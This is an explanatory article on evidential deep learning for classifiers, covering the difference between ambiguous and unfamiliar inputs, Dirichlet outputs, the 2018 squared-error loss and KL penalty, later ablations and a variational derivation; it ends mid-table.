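# Evidential deep learning: can a neural network tell an ambiguous input from one it knows too little about?

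## What is the difference between an ambiguous input and an unfamiliar one?

An input is ambiguous if its label is unclear from the input itself, as with a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9, and unfamiliar if it is unlike anything in the training data, as when a digit classifier receives a picture of a cat. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each class, which doesn't distinguish the two cases. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced a way to train a neural network that should distinguish them in a single pass. The network outputs a distribution over all the sets of class probabilities that might be right. This distribution should be narrow where the training data clearly supports one set and wide where it doesn't. Several researchers, including Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), dispute that the training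 procedure can achieve this.

### What one probability vector leaves out

A neural classifier takes an input x, say a small image of a handwritten digit, and computes a score z_k for each of K classes. A final step, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The results are positive and add up to one. Training adjusts the network's weights so that it gives high probability to the correct labels of the training examples.

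Suppose a two-class network returns (0.5, 0.5). In *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of evidential methods, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) point out that this output can mean two things. The input may lie where the two classes overlap, in a region full of training examples of both, so that an even split is the right answer. Or the network may have had almost no evidence about the input. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of (5, 5) and (0, 0) both give (0.5, 0.5), and any information in their overall size is lost.

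### Two coins

Coin A has come up heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Nobody has ever tossed coin B. One half is a reasonable probability of heads on the next toss of either coin. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) works through an extreme version of this example, in which one coin is known for certain to be fair and the other could have any bias. Averaging over the possible biases gives one half for both coins, which hides the difference in how much we know about them.

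The way out is to keep the distribution over possible biases and not only its average. A probability distribution over possible class probabilities is a second-order distribution. For K classes the standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution, Dir(α), which has one positive parameter α_k per class and a density proportional to

p_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

When every parameter equals 1, the exponents are zero and the density is flat, so every set of class probabilities is equally plausible. If class k then appears N_k times in the data, the probability of those observations is the product of the terms p_k^N_k. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by this product, which adds N_k to each exponent and makes the new parameters α_k + N_k. Each observation therefore raises the parameter for its class by one, so the parameters work as counts that start at 1 for each class.

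Starting from a flat prior, coin A ends at Dir(501, 501) and coin B stays at Dir(1, 1). The mean probability of class k is α_k/S, where the concentration S is the sum of the parameters, so both coins have a mean of one half. Their variances differ. For a class with mean m, the variance is m(1 − m)/(S + 1). Coin A has S = 1,002 and a standard deviation of about 0.016, so its probability of heads is almost certainly between 0.45 and 0.55. Coin B has S = 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. Ten heads in a row would move the estimate from 0.500 to 0.505 for coin A, and to 11/12, or 0.917, for coin B.

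With three classes, every probability vector is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one class. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018), which presents a method closely related to evidential deep learning, describes the shapes a good second-order output should have in this triangle. For a clear input, the distribution should be concentrated in one corner. For an input that could equally well belong to any of the classes, it should be concentrated in the middle, and for an input from outside the training data, it should be spread evenly over the whole triangle. Dir(100, 1, 1), Dir(100, 100, 100) and Dir(1, 1, 1) have roughly these three shapes, and the last two have the same mean.

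As Bengs and colleagues note, a coin can be tossed many times with the same fixed probability, while a particular image usually appears in the training data once at most, with a single label. With no counts for that image, a learning method has to assume that the labels of similar images also carry information about it, in effect treating them as tosses of the same coin. The numbers that an evidential network uses in place of counts are therefore estimates, and unlike a tally of tosses, they can be wrong because of which images the network treats as similar.

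### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and what to do about them

Each input x has true class probabilities, which are how often each label would occur among inputs with exactly the same features. Ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if one knew those probabilities. Missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about what the probabilities are.

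Coin A is nearly a pure case of ambiguity. Coin B is a case of missing knowledge, and its ambiguity is unknown too, since for all anyone can tell it has two heads. More generally, Malinin and Gales point out that uncertainty about the class probabilities makes any estimate of the input's ambiguity uncertain too. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of missing knowledge with no ambiguity. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they would be about a coin toss, but they can look it up in a dictionary and learn that it means head.

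The distinction matters when a system can do something other than answer at once, such as decline to answer or ask for more labelled data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that it may not matter for a system that has to answer immediately. A gambler forced to bet on a single toss should accept the same odds on both coins. If a scanned digit is halfway between a 4 and a 9, another million training digits won't resolve it, but a sharper scan might, or a person who can see the rest of the postcode. If the network has had no training examples of a 7 with a bar through it, a few hundred labelled ones will fix the problem. A system that confuses the two cases will use up its labelling budget on ambiguous digits, or send people cases that a little more training would have fixed.

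### Relative to what?

Whether an input is ambiguous depends on which features the system observes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when plotted along one measurement but separate cleanly once a second is added. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, likewise treats measuring additional features as the practical way to reduce ambiguity. However, a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so the model's lack of knowledge tends to grow as ambiguity falls.

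Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, use a die roll to make the same point. A die is random only for a model that ignores the exact motion of the throw. They also note that atomic decay is an exception, because in standard quantum mechanics no more detailed description would predict when an atom decays. Image classifiers deal with very little randomness of that kind, so for them "irreducible" means irreducible given the features the model uses.

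How much knowledge is missing depends on the set of models under consideration. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with rectangular classifiers, which label points inside the rectangle as positive and points outside as negative. They keep every rectangle that fits the training data and look at three new points. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, all of these rectangles agree on two of the points. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, they agree on none, even though the data is the same. Missing knowledge also depends on the starting belief, or prior. Someone who has handled a lot of ordinary coins might start coin B at Dir(100, 100) instead of Dir(1, 1), and ten straight heads would then move the estimate to 0.52 rather than 0.92.

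Bengs and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge has no ground truth. The process that generates the labels does not determine it, because it depends on the learner's assumptions and data. An experimenter can in principle check an estimate of ambiguity by collecting many labels for the same input and looking at their frequencies. No such measurement exists for missing knowledge, so tests of it are indirect.

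The usual statement that more data removes missing knowledge holds only if the data comes from the relevant part of the input space. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a problem with two regions. Labels in the first region are fair coin flips, while labels in the second all equal a hidden bit, 0 or 1, fixed in advance. If every training example comes from the first region, uncertainty about the second stays at exactly one bit however large the dataset grows, but a single label from the second region removes it. In a noisy version, where a small fraction η of the training data comes from the second region, the number of examples needed grows as 1/η. The construction is artificial, but a digit classifier shown its first cat is in much the same position.

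Some researchers doubt the two-way split altogether. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue that existing discussions are incoherent because they have too few terms for the quantities researchers care about. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* collects popular definitions that contradict one another. These criticisms seem right about loose usage, but they matter less once the features, the set of models and the source of the data are fixed, as they are in most experiments on evidential networks.

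### Unfamiliar inputs and how to score a detector

Nobody can measure missing knowledge directly, so researchers usually test for it with inputs the network should know little about. An out-of-distribution input, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier, comes from a different source than the training data. Malinin and Gales treat uncertainty about such inputs as a separate category. Haußmann and colleagues count it as missing knowledge, which is the simpler convention.

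An ordinary softmax network can return a confident answer to an unfamiliar input when it has no basis for one, which is worse than an uninformative 50/50. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and then fed it other kinds of images. The network gave its top class an average probability of 91% on random noise and 92% on typeset letters.

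The same softmax outputs still worked fairly well for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated a low top probability as a sign of an unfamiliar input and measured how well this worked by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input gets a lower top probability than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The softmax score reached 0.90 for noise and 0.85 for letters. Most genuine digits received even higher probabilities than these inputs, so the score ranked them well even though the probabilities for noise and letters were far too high.

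AUROC measures only how well a score ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this is a weak requirement. A score can rank letters above digits even if its size is meaningless. It may not even measure missing knowledge. If most of the digits are clear and the network spreads its predictions for letters over several classes, a measure of pure ambiguity can separate the two quite well. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. When they make up one input in a thousand, most of the alarms from a detector with a high AUROC can still be false.

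### Disagreement between models

Before evidential networks, the main way to estimate missing knowledge was to measure how much predictions differed among several models that all fit the training data. If five networks each return (0.5, 0.5), their agreement indicates that the input is ambiguous. If their probabilities for the first class are 0.95, 0.05, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the average is still 0.5, but the training data evidently did not determine the prediction. The outputs are in effect samples from an implicit second-order distribution over class probabilities.

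Bayesian neural networks start with a prior distribution over the network's weights and use Bayes' rule to find how plausible each setting of the weights is given the data. The exact calculation takes too much computation for a modern network, so practitioners approximate it and sample settings of the weights, each of which defines a model. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less computation, runs one network many times with a random part of it switched off on each run.

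In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks, five by default, on the full dataset and averaged their predictions. Each network started from different random weights and received the examples in a different order. This simpler method matched or beat the approximate Bayesian methods they compared it with.

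Disagreement is an imperfect measure of missing knowledge, though, and evidential networks should not be judged against it as if it were the truth. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, argue that every current method captures only part of the missing knowledge. In their example, an ensemble fits a curve with a steep, nearly noise-free stretch. The members smooth over that stretch in the same way, so disagreement stays low and their shared error is counted as ambiguity. Young proves that disagreement can depend on the training procedure instead of the missing knowledge. When training drives every member to the same function, disagreement shrinks to zero even if the missing knowledge does not; in one experiment, disagreement fell a thousandfold while the true value stayed flat. When the members fit the training data exactly and are free to vary elsewhere, their disagreement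 is left over from the random starting weights, whose scale the engineer chose.

Researchers developed evidential methods to avoid the extra computation that ensembles and dropout require. Training, storing and running five networks takes about five times the resources of one, and dropout needs many passes for each prediction. Ulmer and colleagues compared the approaches on a classic dataset of iris flowers from three species, using an ensemble of 50 networks, 50 dropout passes and one network of Sensoy and colleagues' kind. At a point between two overlapping species, the single network put its density between those two classes, as most of the ensemble did. At a point far from all the data, its density was nearly flat, while the ensemble and dropout still favoured two of the species. A few hand-picked examples are hardly a test, but they illustrate the appeal of a single network that outputs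 the Dirichlet's parameters directly, with about as much computation as an ordinary prediction.

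## How does evidential deep learning get evidence out of a classifier?

Sensoy and colleagues kept the earlier layers of an ordinary classifier but replaced the final softmax step with one that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. They also trained the network with a different loss, the number that training reduces. Formulas from a theory of reasoning older than deep learning turn the evidence into a belief in each class and a separate amount of uncertainty.

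### Belief with a remainder

Probabilities over a set of possible answers must add up to one, so someone with no idea which is right, as with the untossed coin B, still has to divide the whole amount among them. Jøsang (2013) points out in *Subjective Logic* that a single probability therefore can't express "I don't know".

Dempster in the 1960s and Shafer in 1976 developed a theory that lets an observer leave some belief uncommitted. As Jøsang explains in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, the observer lists the possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and spreads one unit of "belief mass" over subsets of the list. Mass on a single possibility is belief in that possibility, while mass on a larger subset is belief that the truth is somewhere in that subset, with no view on which member it is. Someone looking at a scrawled digit could put 0.7 on the subset {4, 9} and 0.3 on the full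 set of ten digits. Someone who hasn't seen the image would put the whole unit on the full set.

Jøsang's own system, subjective logic, adds a base rate a_k for each possibility, which is its probability before any evidence comes in. When a decision needs ordinary probabilities, the uncommitted mass u is divided among the possibilities in proportion to their base rates, so possibility k, with belief b_k, gets the probability b_k + a_k × u. With little evidence, this probability stays close to the base rate. In an example from Jøsang's tutorial slides, *Subjective Logic* (2016), a statement with belief 0.4, disbelief 0.2, uncertainty 0.4 and a base rate of 0.9 gets the probability 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, identify the base rate as the main difference from Dempster and Shafer's theory.

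Evidential deep learning uses a simple kind of opinion, with mass only on single classes and on the full set:

b_1 + … + b_K + u = 1

For an ambiguous input, this restriction means that the opinion can't assign mass to "a 4 or a 9, but I can't tell which", so the observer has to split that mass between belief in 4 and belief in 9. Gao and colleagues describe a later variant, the hyper-evidential neural network, that allows mass on groups of classes again.

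Every opinion of this kind corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution, once one has fixed the base rates and a positive number W, the prior weight. Write e_k for the evidence for class k and E for the total evidence. Then

b_k = e_k / (E + W),  u = W / (E + W),  α_k = e_k + a_k × W

Sensoy and colleagues gave every class the same base rate, 1/K, and set W = K. The product a_k × W is then 1, so α_k = e_k + 1, and E + W equals the concentration S. The formulas become

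b_k = e_k / S,  u = K / S

Researchers often call this u the vacuity. It equals 1 when there is no evidence and shrinks towards 0 as evidence accumulates. For coin A, with 500 heads and 500 tails, the belief in each side is 500/1,002, or 0.499, and the vacuity is 0.002. For coin B, the vacuity is 1.

Sensoy and colleagues work through a case with ten classes. With no evidence, all ten beliefs are zero, u = 1 and the Dirichlet is flat. Suppose training then raises the belief in the first class to 0.8 and leaves the other nine at zero. The remaining 0.2 is vacuity, so S = 10/0.2 = 50. The evidence for the first class is 50 × 0.8 = 40, and the distribution is Dir(41, 1, …, 1). Its mean for the first class is 41/50 = 0.82, which is higher than the belief of 0.8 because the class also gets a tenth of the vacuity.

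### From scores to evidence

The scores z_k from an ordinary classifier's last layer can be negative. Sensoy and colleagues apply the ReLU function, max(0, z_k), which turns negative scores into zero. The result is the evidence e_k, and adding 1 gives the Dirichlet parameter α_k. The class with the largest mean, α_k/S, is the prediction. The vacuity is computed from the same numbers, so it needs no extra pass through the network.

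The overall size of the scores now determines the amount of evidence, so the scores (5, 5) and (0, 0), which softmax turns into the same output, give different distributions. The first pair gives Dir(6, 6), with a vacuity of 2/12, or 0.17, and the second gives Dir(1, 1), with a vacuity of 1.

Gao and colleagues suggest that "observation" might be a clearer term than "evidence", since e_k represents the number of times someone has seen class k. They also warn that Bayesian statisticians use "evidence" to mean the probability of the data under a model. But the network estimates e_k rather than counting examples, and nothing in the architecture ties 40 units of evidence to 40 similar training images, so whether the amounts mean anything depends on the training.

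ReLU works poorly here because it maps every negative score to zero and has no slope there, so training on an example can't raise the evidence for its true class while that class's score is negative. Most later work uses softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), or the exponential function, which are always positive. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, compared the three in a simplified version of the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 90.1% with softplus, 89.8% with the exponential and 83.6% with ReLU. The ReLU result varied by about six points between runs.

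### Three candidate losses

Each training image has one label, but the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, so training requires a rule for scoring the distribution against the label. Sensoy and colleagues considered three such rules, which all average over class probabilities p drawn from the Dirichlet. Below, c is the true class, and y is the label written as a vector with 1 for class c and 0 elsewhere.

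One option is to average the probability of the observed label over the Dirichlet and take the negative logarithm. This is the marginal likelihood loss:

log S − log α_c

Since α_c/S is the mean probability of the true class, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss applied to the Dirichlet's mean.

The order can also be reversed, by taking the negative logarithm of p_c first and averaging afterwards. That gives the expected cross-entropy:

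ψ(S) − ψ(α_c)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. When the parameters are whole numbers, the difference ψ(S) − ψ(α_c) is the sum 1/α_c + 1/(α_c + 1) + … + 1/(S − 1).

The loss that Sensoy and colleagues adopted is the expected squared error, the average squared distance between y and p. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so it splits into two parts for each class. Writing p̂_k for the mean α_k/S, the loss for one example is the sum over the classes of

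(y_k − p̂_k)² + p̂_k(1 − p̂_k)/(S + 1)

The first part measures how far the mean prediction is from the label, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet.

They chose the squared-error loss because, in their trials, the other two losses produced "excessively high belief masses" and performed less stably. They left a theoretical explanation to future work. One possible explanation is that the squared distance between a label and a probability vector is never more than 2, whereas both logarithmic losses grow without limit as the true class's probability approaches zero, so a few badly wrong examples can dominate the training.

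The three losses also depend differently on concentration. Dir(7, 2, 1) and Dir(70, 20, 10) have the same mean, but the second is much narrower. If the label is the first class, the marginal likelihood loss is 0.357 for both, but the narrower distribution lowers the expected cross-entropy from 0.379 to 0.359 and the expected squared error from 0.182 to 0.145. The two expected losses are therefore lower for a narrower distribution even when the mean is the same, which affects how much evidence a fully trained network will output.

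### What the three propositions establish

Sensoy and colleagues supported their choice of the squared-error loss by proving three facts about it. The first is that, for every class, the variance part is smaller than the squared-error part. They take this to mean that training prioritizes fitting the labels over shrinking the variance. The inequality is true but weaker than that description suggests, because the two parts can be nearly equal. With two classes and an output of Dir(99, 1) for a correctly classified example, the squared errors add up to 0.000200 and the variances to 0.000196.

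The second proposition is that adding evidence for the true class always lowers the squared error, and removing it always raises the squared error. The third is that removing evidence from the wrong class with the most evidence also lowers the squared error. Removing evidence from another wrong class can raise it. For example, if the true class is the first of three, going from Dir(1, 10, 2) to Dir(1, 10, 1) raises the squared error from 1.47 to 1.54, because most of the probability freed from the third class goes to the second, which is also wrong.

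Together, the propositions show that, for a single example with a known label, the loss pushes evidence up for the right class and down for the strongest wrong one. They don't show at what point the evidence stops changing, or what happens when similar images have different labels.

### The penalty on misleading evidence

A network uses the same weights for every input, so training can't adjust the evidence for each image separately. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a digit classifier that learns to treat a large circle as evidence for a zero. Some sixes also contain a large circle. If only a few do, weakening the response to circles would increase the loss on the many zeros more than it would reduce the loss on those sixes, so the network keeps producing evidence for zero on them. Sensoy and colleagues added a penalty intended to shrink the total evidence to zero for examples that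 the network can't classify correctly.

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are the same. The reference point is the flat Dirichlet, Dir(1, …, 1), which stands for "I do not know". Penalising the distance between the network's whole output and the flat Dirichlet would also discourage evidence for the right answer. To avoid this, they first reset the true class's parameter to 1 and leave the other parameters alone. Calling the results α̃_k and their sum S̃, the penalty is

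log[ Γ(S̃) / (Γ(K) × Γ(α̃_1) × … × Γ(α̃_K)) ] + Σ_k (α̃_k − 1)(ψ(α̃_k) − ψ(S̃))

where Γ is the gamma function, which equals (n − 1)! for a whole number n. If the network outputs Dir(41, 1, …, 1) and the first class is right, the reset leaves a flat Dirichlet and the penalty is zero. It would be zero for Dir(4,001, 1, …, 1) as well, since the penalty never takes account of evidence for the true class. The reset requires the label, so it happens only in training. At test time, the network's output stays as it is.

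The loss for each example is then the expected squared error plus λ_t times the penalty, with

λ_t = min(1, t/10)

where t is the number of the current epoch, meaning one pass through the training data. The weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs and stays at 1. Early in training, the network gets many examples wrong that it would later learn to classify, and a strong penalty at that stage could drive their evidence to zero for good. Outputting no evidence for anything makes the penalty zero everywhere, and with ReLU a network has trouble leaving that state because there is no slope to follow.

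The gradual start made a large difference to accuracy in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, which ran for 200 epochs. Accuracy was 88.5% with the standard schedule and 75.0% with the weight fixed at 1 from the beginning, although the two schedules differ only in the first ten epochs. With the weight fixed at 5, accuracy was 32.5%.

### One output, two labels

Suppose a three-class network produces evidence of (6, 1, 0) for some image. Its output is Dir(7, 2, 1), with S = 10, mean probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a vacuity of 0.3. The network predicts the first class.

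If the label is the first class, the squared errors sum to 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. The variances sum to (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9)/11 = 0.042. For the penalty, the reset gives Dir(1, 2, 1), whose divergence from the flat Dirichlet is log 3 − (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.265. With the penalty at full weight, the loss is 0.14 + 0.042 + 0.265, or about 0.45.

If the label is the second class, the prediction is wrong. The squared errors sum to 0.7² + 0.8² + 0.1² = 1.14, and the variances still sum to 0.042. The reset now removes the one unit of evidence for the second class and leaves Dir(7, 1, 1), whose divergence is log 28 − 6 × (1/7 + 1/8) = 1.725. The loss is about 2.91.

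The table compares these two cases with an output of no evidence at all.

| Output | True class | Marginal likelihood | Expected cross-entropy | Expected squared error | Penalty | Squared error plus full penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(7, 2, 1) | first | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Dir(7, 2, 1) | second | 1.61 | 1.83 | 1.18 | 1.73 | 2.91 |
| Dir(1, 1, 1) | any | 1.10 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |

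Under all three losses, having no evidence gives a lower loss than the wrong prediction, even before the penalty is added. For the squared-error loss, the penalty at full weight widens the gap from 0.35 to 2.07. In the first epoch, the penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the wrong prediction's total loss is 1.35, so the penalty does little to discourage early mistakes.

More than half of the correct prediction's loss comes from the penalty on a single unit of evidence for the second class. Without that unit, the output would be Dir(7, 1, 1) and the loss would fall from 0.45 to 0.11. Sensoy and colleagues introduced the penalty for examples that the network can't classify, but the formula applies it to every training example. Chen and colleagues object that some evidence for a wrong class is often reasonable, since a badly written 3 looks a bit like an 8. The objection is strongest for ambiguous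 inputs, where similar examples have different labels and the loss therefore penalizes evidence for each plausible class.

### Which settings are essential?

Chen, Gao and Xu tested how much of the 2018 method is necessary. Their first simplified version, R-EDL, made the prior weight W adjustable and dropped the variance part of the loss. Their second, Re-EDL, also dropped the KL penalty, leaving only the squared error between the label and the Dirichlet's mean. Subjective logic doesn't require any of the three settings they changed.

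Their argument about the prior weight W starts from a task with 100 classes, where the 2018 rule sets W = 100. If the network has 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, the probability of that class is only (100 + 1)/(100 + 100), or about 0.5, which they call highly counter-intuitive. Other papers that use subjective logic differ on the usual value of W. *Using Subjective Logic to Estimate Uncertainty in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2020) gives 2 as the normal value, which would raise the probability in this example to 0.98, while *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) describes W = K as the default.

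The example is a weaker objection than it seems, because the evidence isn't a count of real observations. A network trained with W = 100 can learn to output 10,000 units of evidence where it would otherwise have output 100, which raises the probability to 0.99. Setting W = K is also convenient because zero evidence then gives a flat Dirichlet. With W = 2 and 100 classes, by contrast, each parameter starts at 0.02, and the distribution for zero evidence is concentrated in the corners, where one class has nearly all the probability.

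Chen and colleagues object to the variance part because it reaches zero only with infinite evidence, so it keeps pushing the network towards overconfidence. That is true, but the squared error they keep has the same property. Every wrong class has a parameter of at least W/K, so the mean can match the label exactly only if the evidence for the true class is infinite.

They tested the changes separately and together on CIFAR-10, with six other image collections as unfamiliar inputs. They scored the results by the area under the precision–recall curve, which, like AUROC, measures how well vacuity ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones. The averages, in percent, were as follows.

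| Settings changed from the 2018 recipe | Detection score |
|---|---|
| none | 82.3 |
| variance part dropped | 82.4 |
| prior weight tuned | 83.8 |
| KL penalty dropped | 84.5 |
| prior weight tuned, variance part dropped (R-EDL) | 83.7 |
| all three (Re-EDL) | 85.5 |

The penalty had the largest effect. Scores varied by roughly one to two points between runs. Dropping the variance part alone made no difference, so it seems inessential, but there is little evidence that it does harm. Tuning the prior weight helped by more than a point on its own, but by only 0.3 points once the other two changes were in place. The tuned value on CIFAR-10 was 0.8 per class, close to the original 1.

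The score does not show how the amounts of evidence changed, however. With the 2018 penalty, an average CIFAR-10 test image received about 285 units of evidence in total and an average unfamiliar image about 29. Without the penalty, the figures were about 1,170 and 471. An unfamiliar image with 29 units has a vacuity of 10/39, or 0.26, while one with 471 units has a vacuity of 0.02. So dropping the penalty improved the ranking but made the vacuity of a typical unfamiliar image much lower, when it should be high to signal "I do not know". That may be acceptable for someone who only wants to flag the most suspicious images, but the vacuity can no longer be read as a measure of how little the network knows.

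Chen and colleagues still see some use for the penalty. When they added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, R-EDL, which keeps the penalty, generally did better than Re-EDL. At a noise level of 0.1, for instance, R-EDL classified 45.7% of the images correctly and Re-EDL 44.2%, and R-EDL was also better at telling noisy images from clean ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty acts like ordinary regularisation by keeping the outputs small.

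They consider the new last step essential. A softmax network trained with squared error scored 81.3 on the same detection task. Replacing the exponential with softplus raised this to 83.5, and also adding the constant W/K to each class's score raised it to 85.5. Accuracy was about 90% in all three cases. Training with cross-entropy instead gave a similar gain over softmax, from 80.3 to 84.6. On this evidence, much of the method's success at detecting unfamiliar images comes from an output formula that preserves the overall size of the scores, rather than from the second-order parts of the loss.

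### The loss as variational inference

Sensoy and colleagues built their loss by combining parts that worked in practice. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* that a very similar loss follows from a single probabilistic model. When a distribution is too hard to compute, variational inference approximates it with the closest member of a simpler family.

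They treat the class probabilities p for an image as a hidden quantity with a flat Dirichlet prior. They assume that the label vector y is a noisy copy of p, with Gaussian noise, so its probability density is proportional to exp(−‖y − p‖²/2σ²), where σ sets the size of the noise. What one would like to know is the distribution of p given the image. If someone had observed e_k cases of each class, Bayes' rule would give Dir(e + 1), as it did for the coins. Nobody has such counts, so the network estimates them from the image, and Dir(e + 1) serves as the approximation q. A standard inequality then gives a lower bound on the log probability of the label:

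log P(y | x) ≥ E_q[log P(y | p)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

Training minimises the negative of the right-hand side. With Gaussian noise, the first term becomes the expected squared error, including the variance part that Chen and colleagues dropped. The second becomes a KL penalty that pulls the output towards the flat Dirichlet. Tang and colleagues put an adjustable weight β on the penalty and call the method VI-EDL.

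The derived penalty differs from the 2018 one only in having no reset, so it applies to the evidence for every class, including the true one. For Dir(7, 2, 1), the derived penalty is 1.43 whichever class is right, while the 2018 penalty is 0.27 if the first class is right and 1.73 if the second is. Tang and colleagues regard the reset as a flaw because it lets the network inflate the evidence for the true class, and a network that does so may also produce a lot of evidence when its input is noise.

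The derivation explains the form of the loss better than it explains the choice of squared error. Squared error comes from assuming Gaussian noise, which is an odd model for a label that is always exactly one of K classes. It is more natural to assume that class k occurs with probability p_k. The same steps then lead to the expected cross-entropy, one of two losses that Sensoy and colleagues tried and rejected.

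Tang and colleagues also argue for adding exactly 1 to the evidence. They prove an upper limit on the network's expected loss on new data, and this limit grows with the sum of the prior's parameters. The smallest permitted parameters therefore give the lowest limit. They permit nothing below 1, because smaller values make the prior's density infinite at the edges. The argument for 1 depends entirely on that restriction, and the values that Chen and colleagues found by tuning, 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for handwritten digits, are both below 1. A lower limit also doesn't guarantee a lower loss.

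VI-EDL reached 92.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.0% for the 2018 method, and it detected unfamiliar images better. But it also used a different last layer. This layer compares the direction of an image's internal representation with a learned reference direction for each class, which limits the evidence that any input can receive. With an ordinary last layer and the derived penalty, accuracy fell to 73.9%. Detection was then better than the 2018 method's for photographs of house numbers (AUROC 0.83 against 0.80), but worse for flowers (0.73 against 0.82) and for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10 but with different classes (0.78 against 0.83). So most of VI-EDL's advantage depends on combining the derived loss with the new layer, which the derivation doesn't provide.

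## Which outputs are meant to show ambiguity, and which missing knowledge?

An evidential network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, and its user has to turn that distribution into two numbers, one for ambiguity and one for missing knowledge. The argument that this can work has four premises:

1. A Dirichlet's mean and its concentration can vary independently.
2. The mean shows how ambiguous the input is.
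3. The concentration shows how much training data supports the prediction.
4. Training leads the network to set both correctly.

The claims about training support and training are empirical, and the Dirichlet's formula doesn't guarantee them. The other two can be checked on paper, and both need qualifying. The mean and the concentration are less independent than the two coins suggest, and the mean shows ambiguity only when the concentration is high.

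### Six ways to summarise a Dirichlet

Vacuity, u = K/S, depends only on the concentration. Subjective logic also has a measure of conflict, called dissonance, which Zhao, Ou and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks*, applied to evidential networks. It starts from the balance between the beliefs in two classes:

Bal(i, j) = 1 − |b_i − b_j| / (b_i + b_j)

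The balance is 1 when the two beliefs are equal and 0 when only one of the classes has any. Dissonance then adds up the beliefs, weighting each by its average balance with the others:

dissonance = Σ_i b_i × [ Σ_{j≠i} b_j Bal(i, j) / Σ_{j≠i} b_j ]

Dissonance is zero if fewer than two classes have evidence, because there is no conflict. With two classes, it is twice the smaller belief.

One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is Dir(20, 20, 50), where the evidence is (19, 19, 49) and the beliefs are 0.211, 0.211 and 0.544. The first two classes have a balance of 1 with each other, and each has a balance of 0.559 with the third. The average balance is therefore 0.682 for each of the first two classes and 0.559 for the third. Dissonance is 2 × 0.211 × 0.682 + 0.544 × 0.559 = 0.592.

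Most other measures use entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, which is zero when one class is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an even split between two classes has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats. Writing m for the Dirichlet's mean, the usual measures are:

- The entropy of the mean, H(m), which stands for total uncertainty about the label.
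- The expected entropy, which is the average of H(p) over the Dirichlet and stands for ambiguity. It equals ψ(S + 1) − Σ_k m_k ψ(α_k + 1), where ψ is the digamma function from the training losses.
- The mutual information, which is the entropy of the mean minus the expected entropy and stands for missing knowledge.

If all the plausible probability vectors are identical, averaging them changes nothing and the mutual information is zero. The more they differ, the more evenly their average spreads probability across the classes compared with a typical vector, and the higher the mutual information.

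Differential entropy measures how spread out the Dirichlet itself is. With B(α) = Γ(α_1) × … × Γ(α_K) / Γ(S), it is

log B(α) + (S − K)ψ(S) − Σ_k (α_k − 1)ψ(α_k)

The table gives all six measures for coins A and B, for a coin C that has come up heads in all of its 1,000 tosses, and for two three-class outputs. Entropies are in nats.

| Output | Vacuity | Dissonance | Entropy of the mean | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
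|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
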